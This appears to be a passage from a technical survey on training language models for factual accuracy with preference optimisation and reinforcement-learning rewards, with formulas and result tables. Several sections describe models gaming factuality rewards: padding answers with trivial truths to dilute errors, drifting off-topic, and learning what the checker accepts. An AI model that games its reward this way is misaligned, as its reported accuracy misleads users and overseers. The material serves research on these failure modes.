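Longer answers show a similar effect. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) asked the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2, an open model from Meta, to write biographies. Wikipedia supported 39.1% of its claims, or 55.4% when the model could consult retrieved passages. They then fine-tuned one copy of the model on the biographies written with retrieval and another on those written without. The copy trained on the more accurate biographies ended up slightly less accurate, with 35.7% of its claims supported against 37.9% for the other copy.

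Preference optimisation widened the difference. Lin and colleagues built pairs of biographies in which the one written with retrieval was labelled better than the one written from memory. After training on these pairs, the model's score fell to 23.5%, and unsupported claims rose from 23.7 to 34.9 per biography. The model probably learned to imitate the detail of the biographies written with retrieval, but had no retrieved text to draw on. When both biographies in each pair came from the model's own memory and an automatic fact-checker chose the better one, the score rose to 41.6%.

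### Building the preference pairs

Most factuality training with preferences follows a recipe from Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*. For biographies, it works as follows:

1. A model writes ten short biographies of each of 296 people.
2. GPT-3.5 splits each biography into separate claims.
3. An automatic checker scores every claim, and the average becomes the biography's score.
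4. A program pairs up the biographies of each person and marks the higher-scoring one in each pair as better. Ten biographies give up to 45 pairs, and the program drops ties.
5. The model to be improved first learns to imitate all the sampled biographies, good and bad, and then trains on the pairs.

The procedure needs no human ratings, which saves time because professional fact-checkers in the study by Min and colleagues took about nine minutes per biography. Tian and colleagues sampled the answers from Llama-1 even when training its successor, Llama-2, so the answers need not come from the model being trained. A closely related model with similar knowledge may be enough.

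The last step uses direct preference optimisation. For each pair, the loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(*y*₁|*x*) / π_ref(*y*₁|*x*) ) − log( π(*y*₂|*x*) / π_ref(*y*₂|*x*) ) ] )

- *x* is the prompt, *y*₁ the better answer and *y*₂ the worse one.
- π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer *y*.
- π_ref(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the reference model gives to the same answer. The reference is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training.
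- β controls how far the model may drift from the reference. A common value is 0.1.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

The first logarithm measures how much more likely the better answer has become since training began, and the second does the same for the worse answer. The part in square brackets is the gap between them. At the start, both ratios equal 1, so the gap is 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, the gap becomes log 4, or about 1.39. With β at 0.1, the loss falls only to 0.63. A gap of 20 would reduce it to 0.13. Gaps this large are possible because the probability of a long answer is the product of hundreds of smaller probabilities. As the gap grows, the pair influences the model less.

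The preference loss has no term for truth, so any improvement in accuracy has to come from the choice of answer pairs. The loss reflects which answer was preferred, but not by how much or because of which claims. It also depends only on the gap between the two answers' likelihoods, so training can reduce the loss by making both answers less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further.

### Scoring claims with references or by consistency

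Tian and colleagues compared two ways to score the claims. The reference method uses the automatic version of FActScore, a test by Min and colleagues. A small language model checks each claim against the relevant Wikipedia article, so the method requires a trustworthy text on the subject and a checker that reads it correctly.

The consistency method needs no reference text. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, so "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" becomes "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" A model then answers the question 20 times. If 17 of the answers are the cello, the claim scores 0.85. This relies on correct answers being more consistent than incorrect ones. But if the model gives the same wrong answer every time, a false claim that matches it scores 1.0.

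The reference method worked better than the consistency method in all four of Tian and colleagues' main comparisons. For Llama-2 biographies, the reference method cut unsupported claims from 5.2 to 2.0 per answer and raised supported claims from 12.2 to 17.1. The consistency method cut unsupported claims almost as much, to 2.1, but supported claims fell slightly, to 11.3. On medical questions, consistency training raised Llama-1's false claims from 6.3 to 6.9 per answer. The model's precision still rose by about one percentage point because it also made more true claims.

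*Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (Chen, Thirukovalluru et al., 2025) introduces ACPO, a method that makes consistency scoring faster. ACPO samples 30 answers to each prompt and treats every sentence as one claim. A small program groups sentences with similar meanings. An answer gains one point for each sentence in a group of two or more and loses one point for each sentence that stands alone. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers form the preference pair. Scoring takes about 3 seconds per prompt, compared with 23 minutes for a method that uses GPT-4 to extract and check the claims.

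Removing the point deduction for isolated sentences made ACPO less precise. With Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, its precision on biographies fell from 51.8% to 46.9%, and answers grew from 67 claims to 100. When Chen and colleagues instead preferred the shortest answer, biographies had about 11 claims and a precision of only 42.8%, so brevity alone does not explain ACPO's gain.

### Error rates before and after training

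Huang and Chen (2024), in *FACTALIGN*, used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a method related to DPO that needs a good or bad label for each answer instead of pairs of answers. They applied it to whole answers and to single sentences. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, introduced F-DPO, which uses labels for factual accuracy to correct ordinary preference data.

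The table gives residual rates for these methods and the earlier ones. Except in the F-DPO rows, the rate is the share of claims that the grader did not accept (100% minus the published precision). LongFact is a set of prompts that ask for long, detailed answers on 38 topics, and AlpacaEval is a set of 805 general instructions.

| Method | Model | Test | Grader | Before | After | Claims per answer |
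|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues, references | Llama-2 7B | Biographies | Llama-1 with Wikipedia | 29.9% | 10.5% | 17 → 19 |
| Tian and colleagues, consistency | Llama-2 7B | Biographies | Llama-1 with Wikipedia | 29.9% | 15.4% | 17 → 13 |
| Tian and colleagues, references | Llama-2 7B Chat | Biographies | Llama-1 with Wikipedia | 25.2% | 16.9% | 25 → 24 |
| Tian and colleagues, references | Llama-2 7B | Medical questions | Llama-1 with Wikipedia | 36.5% | 21.7% | 19 → 16 |
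| FLAME, pilot study | Llama-2 7B | Biographies | Llama with Wikipedia | 62.1% | 58.4% | 35 → 36 |
| FactAlign, original | Llama-3 8B | Biographies | GPT-3.5 with Wikipedia | 45.0% | 37.2% | 51 → 56 |
| FactAlign, original | Gemma 2B | LongFact | GPT-3.5 with Wikipedia | 22.6% | 20.4% | 67 → 135 |
| FactAlign, rerun by Chen and colleagues | Llama-3 8B | Biographies | FActScore | 44.1% | 42.9% | 61 → 57 |
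| ACPO | Llama-3 8B | Biographies | FActScore | 44.1% | 42.0% | 61 → 68 |
| ACPO | Phi-3-mini | Biographies | FActScore | 58.3% | 48.2% | 88 → 67 |
| F-DPO | Qwen3-8B | Held-out prompts | GPT-4o-mini | 42.4% of answers | 8.4% of answers | – |
| F-DPO | Qwen3-8B | AlpacaEval | GPT-4o-mini | 1.7% of answers | 3.0% of answers | – |

The best claim-level result comes from Tian and colleagues, who cut the error rate from 29.9% to 10.5% with a model trained only to write biographies. The 58% reduction in their abstract compares this model with Llama-2 Chat, Meta's general assistant. When they trained Llama-2 Chat itself, its error rate fell by about a third on biographies but by only an eighth on medical questions, where the number of false claims barely changed (from 5.5 to 5.3 per answer). These smaller reductions are more relevant to anyone who wants to improve an existing chatbot.

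Human raters confirmed the improvement but found more remaining errors than the automatic grader, which had also supplied the training signal. In a sample of Llama-1 biographies, they judged 84.6% of claims accurate after training, up from 58.2%, while the automatic score for the trained model was 92.1%. The residual error rate was therefore about 15% by human judgment and 8% by the automatic score. On medical questions, the human scores were slightly higher than the automatic ones. The trained models also wrote in simpler, more direct sentences, and some biographies no longer followed chronological order.

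When training makes answers longer, the number of unsupported claims can rise even as their share falls. FactAlign lowered Gemma's rate of unsupported claims on LongFact by about two percentage points but doubled the length of its answers. Multiplying the rates by the number of claims gives roughly 15 unsupported claims per answer before training and 28 after. Supported claims also rose, from about 52 to 108. Huang and Chen intended answers to contain more claims, since their method rewards answers for containing up to 100 claims as well as for precision. ACPO produced a smaller increase in Llama-3's biographies, where unsupported claims rose from about 27 to 29 even though their share fell.

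FLAME addressed the broader problem of training an assistant that does more than write biographies. It uses the model to identify which instructions call for factual answers. For those, supervised fine-tuning uses the base model's own answers instead of human-written ones, to avoid training the model on unfamiliar facts. For other requests, such as a story about a pig who goes to the moon, it keeps the human answers. Preference training then combines pairs chosen for accuracy with pairs chosen for how well they follow instructions. On the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-2, this raised precision on biographies by 5.6 percentage points over the standard procedure. Its answers also beat the standard model's 51.2% of the time in a comparison of general helpfulness, so the extra accuracy seems to have come with little loss of helpfulness.

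### Why the results differ so much

The choice of test affects the measured error rate as much as the choice of training method does. Tian and colleagues and Lin and colleagues (in FLAME) both started with the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and checked its biographies against Wikipedia, but the error rate before preference training was 30% in the first study and 62% in FLAME. Tian and colleagues asked for short biographies of well-known people, while the biographies in FLAME were twice as long and covered a more varied group of 183 people. Min and colleagues had already shown that accuracy falls steeply for obscure people and towards the end of long answers.

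FactAlign allows a closer comparison because two groups tested it on Llama-3. Huang and Chen report that precision on biographies rose from 55.0% to 62.8%. When Chen and colleagues reran the method as a baseline for ACPO, precision rose only from 55.9% to 57.1%. Before FactAlign training, the model scored nearly the same in both papers, so most of the discrepancy must arise during or after that training.

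Differences in training data may be one reason the results differ. Chen and colleagues trained on 2,097 LongFact prompts, while Huang and Chen generated new prompts for each of three rounds of training and mixed in general preference data, both of which mattered in their own tests. A method can also lose some of its advantage when researchers who did not design it choose the settings. But the rerun was not worse in every case. FactAlign raised Phi-3-mini's precision by 5.4 points in the rerun, compared with 2.9 in the original paper. The original experiment started from 58.3% precision with 37 claims per biography, and the rerun from 41.7% with 88 claims. The size of a gain under one set of conditions is evidently a poor guide to its size under another.

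Temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely words, can also affect a comparison. In Chen and colleagues' main table, the untrained Phi-3-mini scores 41.7%, which matches its result at a temperature of 0.6, while ACPO's 51.8% comes from a temperature of 0. The untrained model scores 42.9% at a temperature of 0, so about one point of the ten-point gain probably comes from the difference in temperature rather than from training.

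F-DPO's headline result, a fall from 42.4% to 8.4%, uses a different measure. GPT-4o-mini scores each answer out of 10 for factual accuracy, and the "hallucination rate" is the share of answers that score below 5. Under the scoring guide, an answer with minor inaccuracies can still get 8 or 9, so the 91.6% of answers that score 5 or more may include some with errors.

The score depends on whether the model refuses harmful requests as well as on accuracy. One test prompt asked for a guide to breaking an agency's encryption. GPT-4o-mini rated an answer that complied 1 out of 10, partly for promoting illegal acts, and rated a refusal 9 out of 10. If the test set contains many such prompts, part of the fall reflects better refusals. In the paper, GPT-4o-mini's ratings correlated at 0.8 with human ratings on a sample. This supports the general direction of the result but does not separate better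 refusals from better accuracy.

On AlpacaEval, the same Qwen3-8B model had a hallucination rate of 1.7% before F-DPO, which left little room for improvement, and 3.0% after it. The difference is about ten answers out of 805, so it may be noise, but it does not support Chaduvula and colleagues' statement that F-DPO consistently reduces hallucination on this test.

### When preferences reward fluency

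Ordinary preference data can make models less accurate. In an example from Chaduvula and colleagues, an annotator judging answers to a question about the capital of Australia may prefer a confident, polished sentence naming Sydney to the single word "Canberra". DPO then makes the false answer more likely. In their experiments, standard DPO raised the hallucination rate in five of seven models. Lin and colleagues found that the usual reward also favours longer and more detailed answers, which leave more room for false claims.

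F-DPO makes two changes. It starts with pairs from a public dataset and has GPT-4o-mini label each answer as factual or hallucinated. If the preferred answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, the method swaps them. It then modifies the loss for every pair with one factual and one hallucinated answer by subtracting a constant, λ, from the gap:

loss = −log σ( β × (gap − λ) )

With λ set to 100, the pair keeps most of its influence until the gap approaches 100. In standard DPO, that influence starts to fade as soon as the gap rises above zero. The change therefore keeps pushing the model to separate true answers from false ones, while pairs whose answers are equally factual follow the ordinary loss.

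Each change helped on its own. For Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model tested, standard DPO left a hallucination rate of 8.0%. Swapping the mislabelled pairs reduced it to 3.6%, changing the loss reduced it to 3.2%, and doing both reduced it to 0.8%. The results were weaker for the two Gemma models. In the smaller one, F-DPO did better than standard DPO but left the rate at 11.6%, up from 9.8% before any of this training.

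### Noisy labels and summaries

Swapping helps only if the labels are right. Automatic checkers make mistakes, and a wrong label trains the model to prefer the less accurate answer. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) studied this problem in one-sentence summaries of news articles and Reddit posts. These summaries are grounded in a source text, so the model's memory is of little use.

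Their method combines two lightweight checkers. One compares the meaning of the summary with that of the source, and the other estimates whether the source implies the summary. Raw scores from different checkers are hard to combine, so the method uses each score only to decide which of two summaries is better. It keeps a pair only if both checkers agree, which removed 27% to 37% of the pairs. It also favours pairs with very similar wording, such as the model's two most probable summaries, so that they are more likely to differ in facts than in style.

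Ye and colleagues graded the results with a third checker, AlignScore, which rates consistency with the source from 0 to 100. The results are average scores, so subtracting them from 100 does not give error rates. On news articles, BART, a small summarisation model from before the chatbot era, improved from 61.9 to 86.6. LLaMA-3.2 improved from 86.1 to 88.7, and a DeepSeek reasoning model improved from 82.5 to 83.2. The newer models' scores were already high. The labels for the reasoning model did not count errors in the reasoning before its summary.

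Bad labels did a lot of damage in the same experiments. An earlier method assumed that beam search, which looks for the most probable text overall, always produced more accurate summaries than simpler procedures. Its summaries are more accurate on average, but often not in an individual pair. Training BART on similar pairs labelled by this rule lowered its score from 61.9 to 36.3. When the two checkers chose the better summary from the same kinds of pairs, training raised the score to 86.1.

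A single checker was less reliable than two, and sometimes left a model worse than before training. Requiring the two checkers to agree improved results further in 11 of 16 comparisons. Results were slightly worse in the other five, four of which were on Reddit posts. This may be because the requirement discards useful pairs along with mislabelled ones. Training on general human preferences lowered AlignScore for all three models that Ye and colleagues tested it on.

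Preference training made the summaries more consistent, but ChatGPT, asked to judge overall quality, preferred the summaries from before that training in seven of eight comparisons. It tended to favour more detailed summaries, and the trained models left some details out. These omissions may matter little in a one-sentence summary, but they probably account for part of the improvement in consistency.

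### Outdated answers

DPO usually trains on a fixed set of answer pairs. As the model changes, these answers become less like what it would write, so the pairs correct mistakes it may no longer make and miss new ones. Huang and Chen found that repeated training on the same data made results worse, and that their data was out of date after a single pass.

To fix this, they sampled and checked new answers before each of three rounds. On LongFact, this raised Gemma's combined score for precision and length from 77.1 after one round to 86.5 after three. Precision rose only from 78.4% to 79.6%, so the later rounds mainly taught the model to say more at about the same level of accuracy. Online reinforcement learning extends this approach by sampling new answers throughout training.

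New answers don't help if the model is already overfitting. When Chen and colleagues tried a second round of ACPO on Phi-3-mini, precision on biographies fell from 51.8% to 48.2%, even though the model's answers became more consistent with one another, which is what the method rewards. They attribute the drop to overfitting to the training prompts. One would also expect this failure from consistency scoring in general, since a model's answers can become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

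### Pairs with two wrong answers

For a difficult question, every sampled answer may be wrong. DPO then trains the model to favour one flawed answer over another. If the preferred answer has two errors and the rejected one has six, this is some improvement, but the training also reinforces the two errors.

In F-DPO's data, both answers are hallucinated in 10,000 of the 45,000 pairs. The method keeps the original preference between them, even though that preference may rest on clarity or style. Chaduvula and colleagues argue for keeping these pairs because removing them tripled the hallucination rate of Qwen2.5-14B, from 0.8% to 2.4%. Removing them also raised the rate slightly in Qwen3-8B and LLaMA-3-8B, but lowered it in Qwen2-7B, from 8.2% to 6.2%, and in Gemma-2-9B.

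The labels create some of these pairs. The judge that prepared the training data was told to mark an answer as hallucinated for any flaw, including vagueness. An answer with one slip therefore gets the same label as one that is mostly invented, and the labels provide no factual basis for preferring one over the other. Scoring individual claims would show which answer is better, but DPO would still reward the whole winning answer, including its mistakes.

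FactAlign avoids this problem by labelling each sentence. A sentence counts as good only if the checker supports every claim in it, so training can encourage the accurate sentences in an answer and discourage the others. In a one-round test with Gemma, removing the sentence labels lowered precision from 78.4% to 73.3%. Huang and Chen also found that the sentence-level loss occasionally made training unstable, probably because they had far less factuality data than general preference data. Labels this detailed depend more on the checker, since one wrong verdict on a claim is enough to get an accurate sentence labelled as bad.

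## Reinforcement learning with factuality rewards

In online reinforcement learning, a checker scores the model's new answers throughout training. Published experiments with factuality rewards have cut error rates by under 10% to about 85%, although the experiments measure different things. The model learns whatever raises its score, so it may make fewer errors, but it may also write less, pad its answers with easy facts, or switch to a subject it knows better.

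### The training loop

Each round of training has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt.
2. A checker gives each answer a score, the reward.
3. The training algorithm makes the higher-scoring answers more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely.
4. The updated model answers the next prompts.

Researchers call the model in training the policy. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), a paper on factual accuracy in long answers, gives the usual goal, which is to make the average of this quantity as large as possible:

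*r*(*x*, *y*) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward for answer *y* to prompt *x*. The KL term measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a frozen reference model, as in DPO, and β sets the weight of this term.

Most of the studies below use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 in work on mathematical reasoning. GRPO judges each answer against the others to the same prompt. If the answers earn rewards *R*₁ to *R*_K, the advantage of answer *i* is

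*A*_i = (*R*_i − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Suppose four answers score 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5. The mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.14, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the first answer more likely and the last one less likely. If all four had scored the same, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the prompt. The advantage applies to the whole answer, so a true sentence in a low-scoring answer gets the same negative advantage as a false one.

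Checking claims during reinforcement learning takes a lot of computing. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) used VeriScore, which splits an answer into claims and checks them with web searches. (This is a different Chen from the developer of ACPO.) The original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer. The researchers reduced this to under five seconds by running its steps in parallel on 32 GPUs.

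*Baichuan-M3* (2026), a paper on a medical model, stored earlier verdicts and reused them for claims with the same meaning. This removed about 85% of the searches. It also introduced some errors, because the system could treat two claims as the same when they differed slightly in drug dose.

### Rewarding the share of supported claims

The most obvious reward is precision, as judged by the checker. Chen and colleagues wanted to use it on reasoning models, which were less accurate than ordinary ones on long factual answers. Across six test sets, the share of unsupported claims was 10 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for the related DeepSeek-V3, and 13 points higher for QwQ-32B than for Qwen2.5-32B. Chen and colleagues suspect that the reasoning models' training on mathematics and code neglected factual accuracy.

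They started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and taught it to reason before answering by having it imitate its own most precise answers to about 3,000 prompts. GRPO on another 4,000 prompts followed, with the reward

*R* = *F*/(*T* + 1) + λ × log(1 + *F*) + μ × *W*

- *F* is the number of supported claims and *T* the number of all claims.
- *W* is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original Llama, and 0 otherwise.
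- λ and μ set the weight of detail and of relevance.

An answer in the wrong format scores −1. The table shows the results with different parts of the reward switched on and off. The figures are averages over the six test sets, and the win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Unsupported share of claims | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate |
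|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 30.3% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 25.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 31.9% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 32.9% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 33.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

When Chen and colleagues rewarded a model only for precision, the average number of claims per answer fell only from about 46 to 40, while supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0. They warn that this reward will lead to much shorter answers, since one correct fact is far easier to produce than fifty, but their averages do not show this. That may be partly because they added 1 to the reward's denominator to avoid dividing by zero. An answer with one true claim therefore scores 1/2, while an answer with 50 true claims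 scores 50/51, so the reward slightly favours longer answers.

The answers became less relevant. Asked in an early experiment who Leon Wildes was, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. This answer would score well on both precision and detail, which explains why, in the third row of the table, adding a reward for detail improved both factual measures but produced the answers that GPT-4o judged worst.

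The relevance term largely fixed this. The researchers recommend the model that uses precision and relevance, with the detail term switched off. It made half as many unsupported claims per answer as the original model and more supported ones, so it did not improve simply by saying less. The rate of unsupported claims is still high, at 32% on average. On biographies, it fell from 74% to 53%.

The DPO model was almost as precise as the model trained online, with an unsupported share of 32.2%, but its win rate was only 37.8%. Some of the gap in win rate probably comes from the reward rather than online training, because the DPO pairs were chosen for precision without regard to relevance. GRPO with a reward for precision alone had a win rate of 43.5%.

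VeriScore supplied both the training reward and the final grades, though it used different language models for the two. Nobody checked the answers by hand, so some of the gain may come from the model learning what VeriScore accepts.

### Dilution

Suppose an answer makes 20 claims and 4 are unsupported, a rate of 20%. If the model adds 20 trivial truths, the rate becomes 4 in 40, or 10%, and the reader still gets all four errors. *Baichuan-M3* describes this as dilution, and warns of it for any reward of the form

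*R* = *R*_task − α × (unsupported claims / all claims)

where *R*_task measures how well an answer meets a list of clinical requirements, from 0 to 1. A model can also respond to the penalty with excessive caution, giving short answers that leave out useful advice.

Against dilution, the Baichuan team groups claims with the same meaning and counts each group once. It also gives each remaining claim a weight, and replaces the plain share with

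*R*_fact = −(total weight of refuted and uncertain claims) / (total weight of all claims)

The weights should penalize an error in a central diagnosis more than one in a passing remark. But each claim is weighted by its similarity to the closest sentence in the answer, not by its importance. A trivial fact with a sentence to itself would match that sentence almost perfectly, so it would get a high weight. The method stops a model from diluting its errors by repeating itself, but the model could still halve the penalty by adding 20 different trivial truths. The clinical requirements may discourage such padding, since they can deduct points as well as award them.

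Against excessive caution, the team makes the penalty depend on the quality of the answer:

*R* = *R*_task + λ(*R*_task) × *R*_fact

The multiplier λ is less than 0.01 when the task score is 0.75, exactly 0.5 when it is 0.85, and more than 0.99 when it is 0.95. Training therefore penalizes unsupported claims only after the model has learned to give good medical answers.

The team tested the trained model on HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions. Without the factuality reward, a checker refuted 4.68% of the model's claims and found too little evidence for another 3.64%. With it, the rates were 2.45% and 2.07%. The HealthBench score fell slightly, from 66.2 to 65.1. In a separate comparison, a fixed penalty reduced errors by about as much but severely lowered the score, so the variable penalty does seem to prevent the loss of useful content. It is harder to tell whether it prevented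 dilution, because the final rates are shares of all claims and the comparison does not include the number of claims per answer.

*Baichuan-M3* also compares the model's false claims with what the model appeared to know when probed separately. After training, 44.9% of the remaining false claims matched the model's mistaken knowledge, a higher share than before. The reward thus seems to have removed mainly errors that the model had the knowledge to avoid. The paper describes the remaining errors as predominantly "honest errors", but this is an overstatement because the share is below half.

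### All-or-nothing rewards

Dilution is impossible if a single error costs the whole reward. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) proposes a reward of this type, the binary retrieval-augmented reward. A checker compares the answer with retrieved documents and returns one of two scores:

*R* = 1 if the answer passes the check, and 0 if it fails

An all-or-nothing reward gives an answer 0 if it contains any error, so adding trivial truths to a flawed answer doesn't raise its score. Each extra claim is also another chance to fail, which gives the model a strong incentive to be brief. If 5% of a model's sentences are wrong, independently of one another, an answer of 3 sentences passes 86% of the time and an answer of 15 sentences only 46% of the time, although the expected share of correct sentences is 95% for both. The reward also scores an answer with one slip the same as an answer with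 ten inventions. If every answer in a GRPO group contains an error, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

*From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of an all-or-nothing reward by training two small open models, Qwen3-4B and a version of Llama that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Half of the 4,000 prompts came with documents, and the judge checked every sentence of the response against them. For the other half, the judge relied on general knowledge.

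In early runs, the Llama model's answers became much shorter within a few training steps, so the researchers added a fixed penalty for answers too short to judge. The all-or-nothing reward still cut the Llama model's claims from 19.4 to 8.6 per answer and Qwen's from 16.0 to 11.7. The share of answers with at least one unsupported sentence fell from 79% to 49% for Llama and from 79% to 59% for Qwen.

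Wang and colleagues also tried adding the detail and relevance terms from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. This hardly helped on Llama, where answers still contained only 8.9 claims on average. It was not a fair test of the original method, because it kept the all-or-nothing score where the original used precision. The detail term is too small to offset the penalty for an error. Going from 9 supported sentences to 19 adds 0.07 to the reward, while one error subtracts 1.

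### Rubric rewards

Wang and colleagues' own remedy is to tell the checker what a good answer should contain. For every question, two language models each draft a rubric, a checklist of required and optional points, and a third model merges the drafts. An answer's coverage is

- 0.8 × (required points covered / required points), if any required point is missing
- 0.8 + 0.2 × (optional points covered / optional points), if none is missing

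The full reward combines three scores:

*R* = 0.5 × *G* + 0.4 × coverage + 0.1 × *W*

*G* is the all-or-nothing score, and *W* is again 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's.

An example with the 5% error rate from above and a question with ten required points shows the effect on length. Leaving *W* aside, a 3-sentence answer that covers two of the points has an expected reward of about 0.49. A 15-sentence answer that covers all ten has an expected reward of about 0.55, although it is much more likely to contain an error. Under *G* alone, the short answer has the higher expected reward, 0.86 compared with 0.46.

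The next table compares five rewards. The first three columns of results are averages over four tests of factual accuracy. CL-bench is a set of tasks with its own checklists. The last column shows the share of creative-writing comparisons the model won against a fixed opponent.

| Model and reward | Answers with an unsupported sentence | Rubric coverage | Claims per answer | CL-bench | Creative writing |
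|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no training | 78.6% | 45.9% | 16.0 | 12.6% | 20.8% |
| All-or-nothing | 58.8% | 33.4% | 11.7 | 9.0% | 10.8% |
| All-or-nothing, detail, relevance | 69.2% | 41.8% | 19.9 | 13.1% | 20.6% |
| All-or-nothing, rubric | 74.2% | 48.0% | 23.0 | 13.5% | 18.0% |
| All-or-nothing, rubric, relevance | 72.7% | 49.9% | 24.9 | 13.6% | 29.2% |
| Rubric only | 90.3% | 54.6% | 36.0 | 15.9% | 37.6% |
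| Llama 8B, no training | 79.4% | 36.4% | 19.4 | 6.4% | 4.6% |
| All-or-nothing | 48.8% | 16.3% | 8.6 | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| All-or-nothing, detail, relevance | 50.4% | 22.3% | 8.9 | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| All-or-nothing, rubric | 50.1% | 45.7% | 17.3 | 7.5% | 2.8% |
| All-or-nothing, rubric, relevance | 61.8% | 46.1% | 17.8 | 9.5% | 5.8% |
| Rubric only | 85.1% | 52.8% | 34.5 | 9.2% | 5.6% |

The reward with all three parts was the only one that improved both models on accuracy, CL-bench and creative writing. The share of Qwen's answers with an error fell from 78.6% to 72.7%, even though the answers contained over 50% more claims. On Llama, the rubric without the relevance term did about as well on accuracy as the all-or-nothing reward and kept twice as many claims.

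Using a rubric alone as the reward made both models less accurate. The judge gave credit for mentioning a point, and nothing in the reward discouraged false details around it. The Baichuan team saw a similar problem with its previous model. Once that model met the common clinical requirements, training pushed it to add rarer details for the remaining points, which raised the risk of errors.

None of these rewards made Qwen's closed-book biographies reliable. About 10% of the biographies had no unsupported sentences before training, and fewer than 1% did after training with every reward. Rubric coverage on the same test fell from about 39% to about 4%, even for models trained with a rubric reward. The drop is so uniform that the researchers may have tested the untrained model under different conditions. If so, the averages in the table understate how much training helped Qwen. Wang and colleagues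 say only that closed-book accuracy stays near zero, which they attribute to what the models know about the people described.

### Creative writing

The rewards that improved accuracy most in these experiments halved Qwen's success at creative writing and reduced Llama's even more. In *HARPO*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this loss. They trained models to summarise documents and answer questions from them, and also to write creatively.

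They first trained a judge to mark the passages in an answer that the source does not support. If the judge marks nothing, the answer gets 1 point plus a writing reward, which depends on a comparison with a reference answer. If it marks anything, the answer gets no writing reward and a penalty:

*R* = −(length of the unsupported passages / length of the answer)

During training, the share of prompts for creative writing falls smoothly from 95% to 5%. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B. The scores for creative writing and hard general prompts come from the Arena-Hard benchmark.

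| Reward | Summaries with an unsupported passage | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.34% | 16.95% | 11.16% |
| Faithfulness only | 0.72% | 9.74% | 5.29% |
| Writing only | 24.31% | 43.35% | 11.45% |
| Average of the two | 3.73% | 28.83% | 5.63% |
| HARPO | 1.08% | 27.54% | 12.35% |

When faithfulness was the only reward, the model's answers became shorter and its score on hard general prompts fell by half, so the damage extended beyond fiction. HARPO kept nearly all of the gain in faithfulness and raised both other scores. It also reduced the error rate on questions about several documents from 3.29% to 1.02%. Four other models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, also improved on all four measures.

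The schedule seems to matter at least as much as the rule about writing rewards. When Yu and colleagues kept the rule but mixed the two kinds of prompt at random, 4.09% of summaries had an unsupported passage, no better than with a simple average of the two rewards. When they reversed the schedule and ended on creative writing, the rate was 9.64%, higher than before training. A model probably leans towards whatever it was trained on last, so it is unclear how long the gains would survive further training on something else.

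The residual rate of 1.08% amounts to 9 of 831 summaries, from a single training run. It is also likely to be too low, because the judge that supplied the rewards also graded the final summaries. In a test on other, human-annotated summaries, the judge caught only 61% of those with an unsupported passage. Training can remove the errors the judge detects while leaving those it misses. Yu and colleagues acknowledge the problem of using the same judge for both.

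### Rewarding single steps

All the rewards so far score the whole answer, which for a reasoning model can include hundreds of lines of working with one mistake in the middle. In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for such mistakes in Qwen3-4B's answers to 2,500 problems. Where the final answer was wrong, a larger model found the faulty step and turned it into a separate question. Qwen3-4B answered that question correctly in nearly 70% of these cases. Much larger models often did the same in the TrapQA experiments.

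Since the model knows these facts, its other attempts at the problem will often get them right. GRPO produces several attempts anyway, so the researchers compare them and need no outside source. Each step in an answer gets the score

step score = sum over the other answers of α × *s*

where *s* is +1 if the other answer implies the step, −1 if it contradicts the step and 0 otherwise. The weight α is 0.8 if the other answer reached the right result and 0.2 if it did not. Suppose four correct answers agree with a step and three wrong ones contradict it. The score is 4 × 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 2.6, so the step looks sound.

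The method then multiplies the advantage of the whole answer by a separate factor for each step:

factor = 1 + 0.05 × *z* if the advantage is positive, or 1 − 0.05 × *z* if it is negative

Here *z* is the number of standard deviations between the step's score and the average for that answer, and the factor stays between 0.8 and 1.2. A step that scores two standard deviations below average gets 10% less credit in a good answer and 10% more blame in a bad one. Larger adjustments made training less stable.

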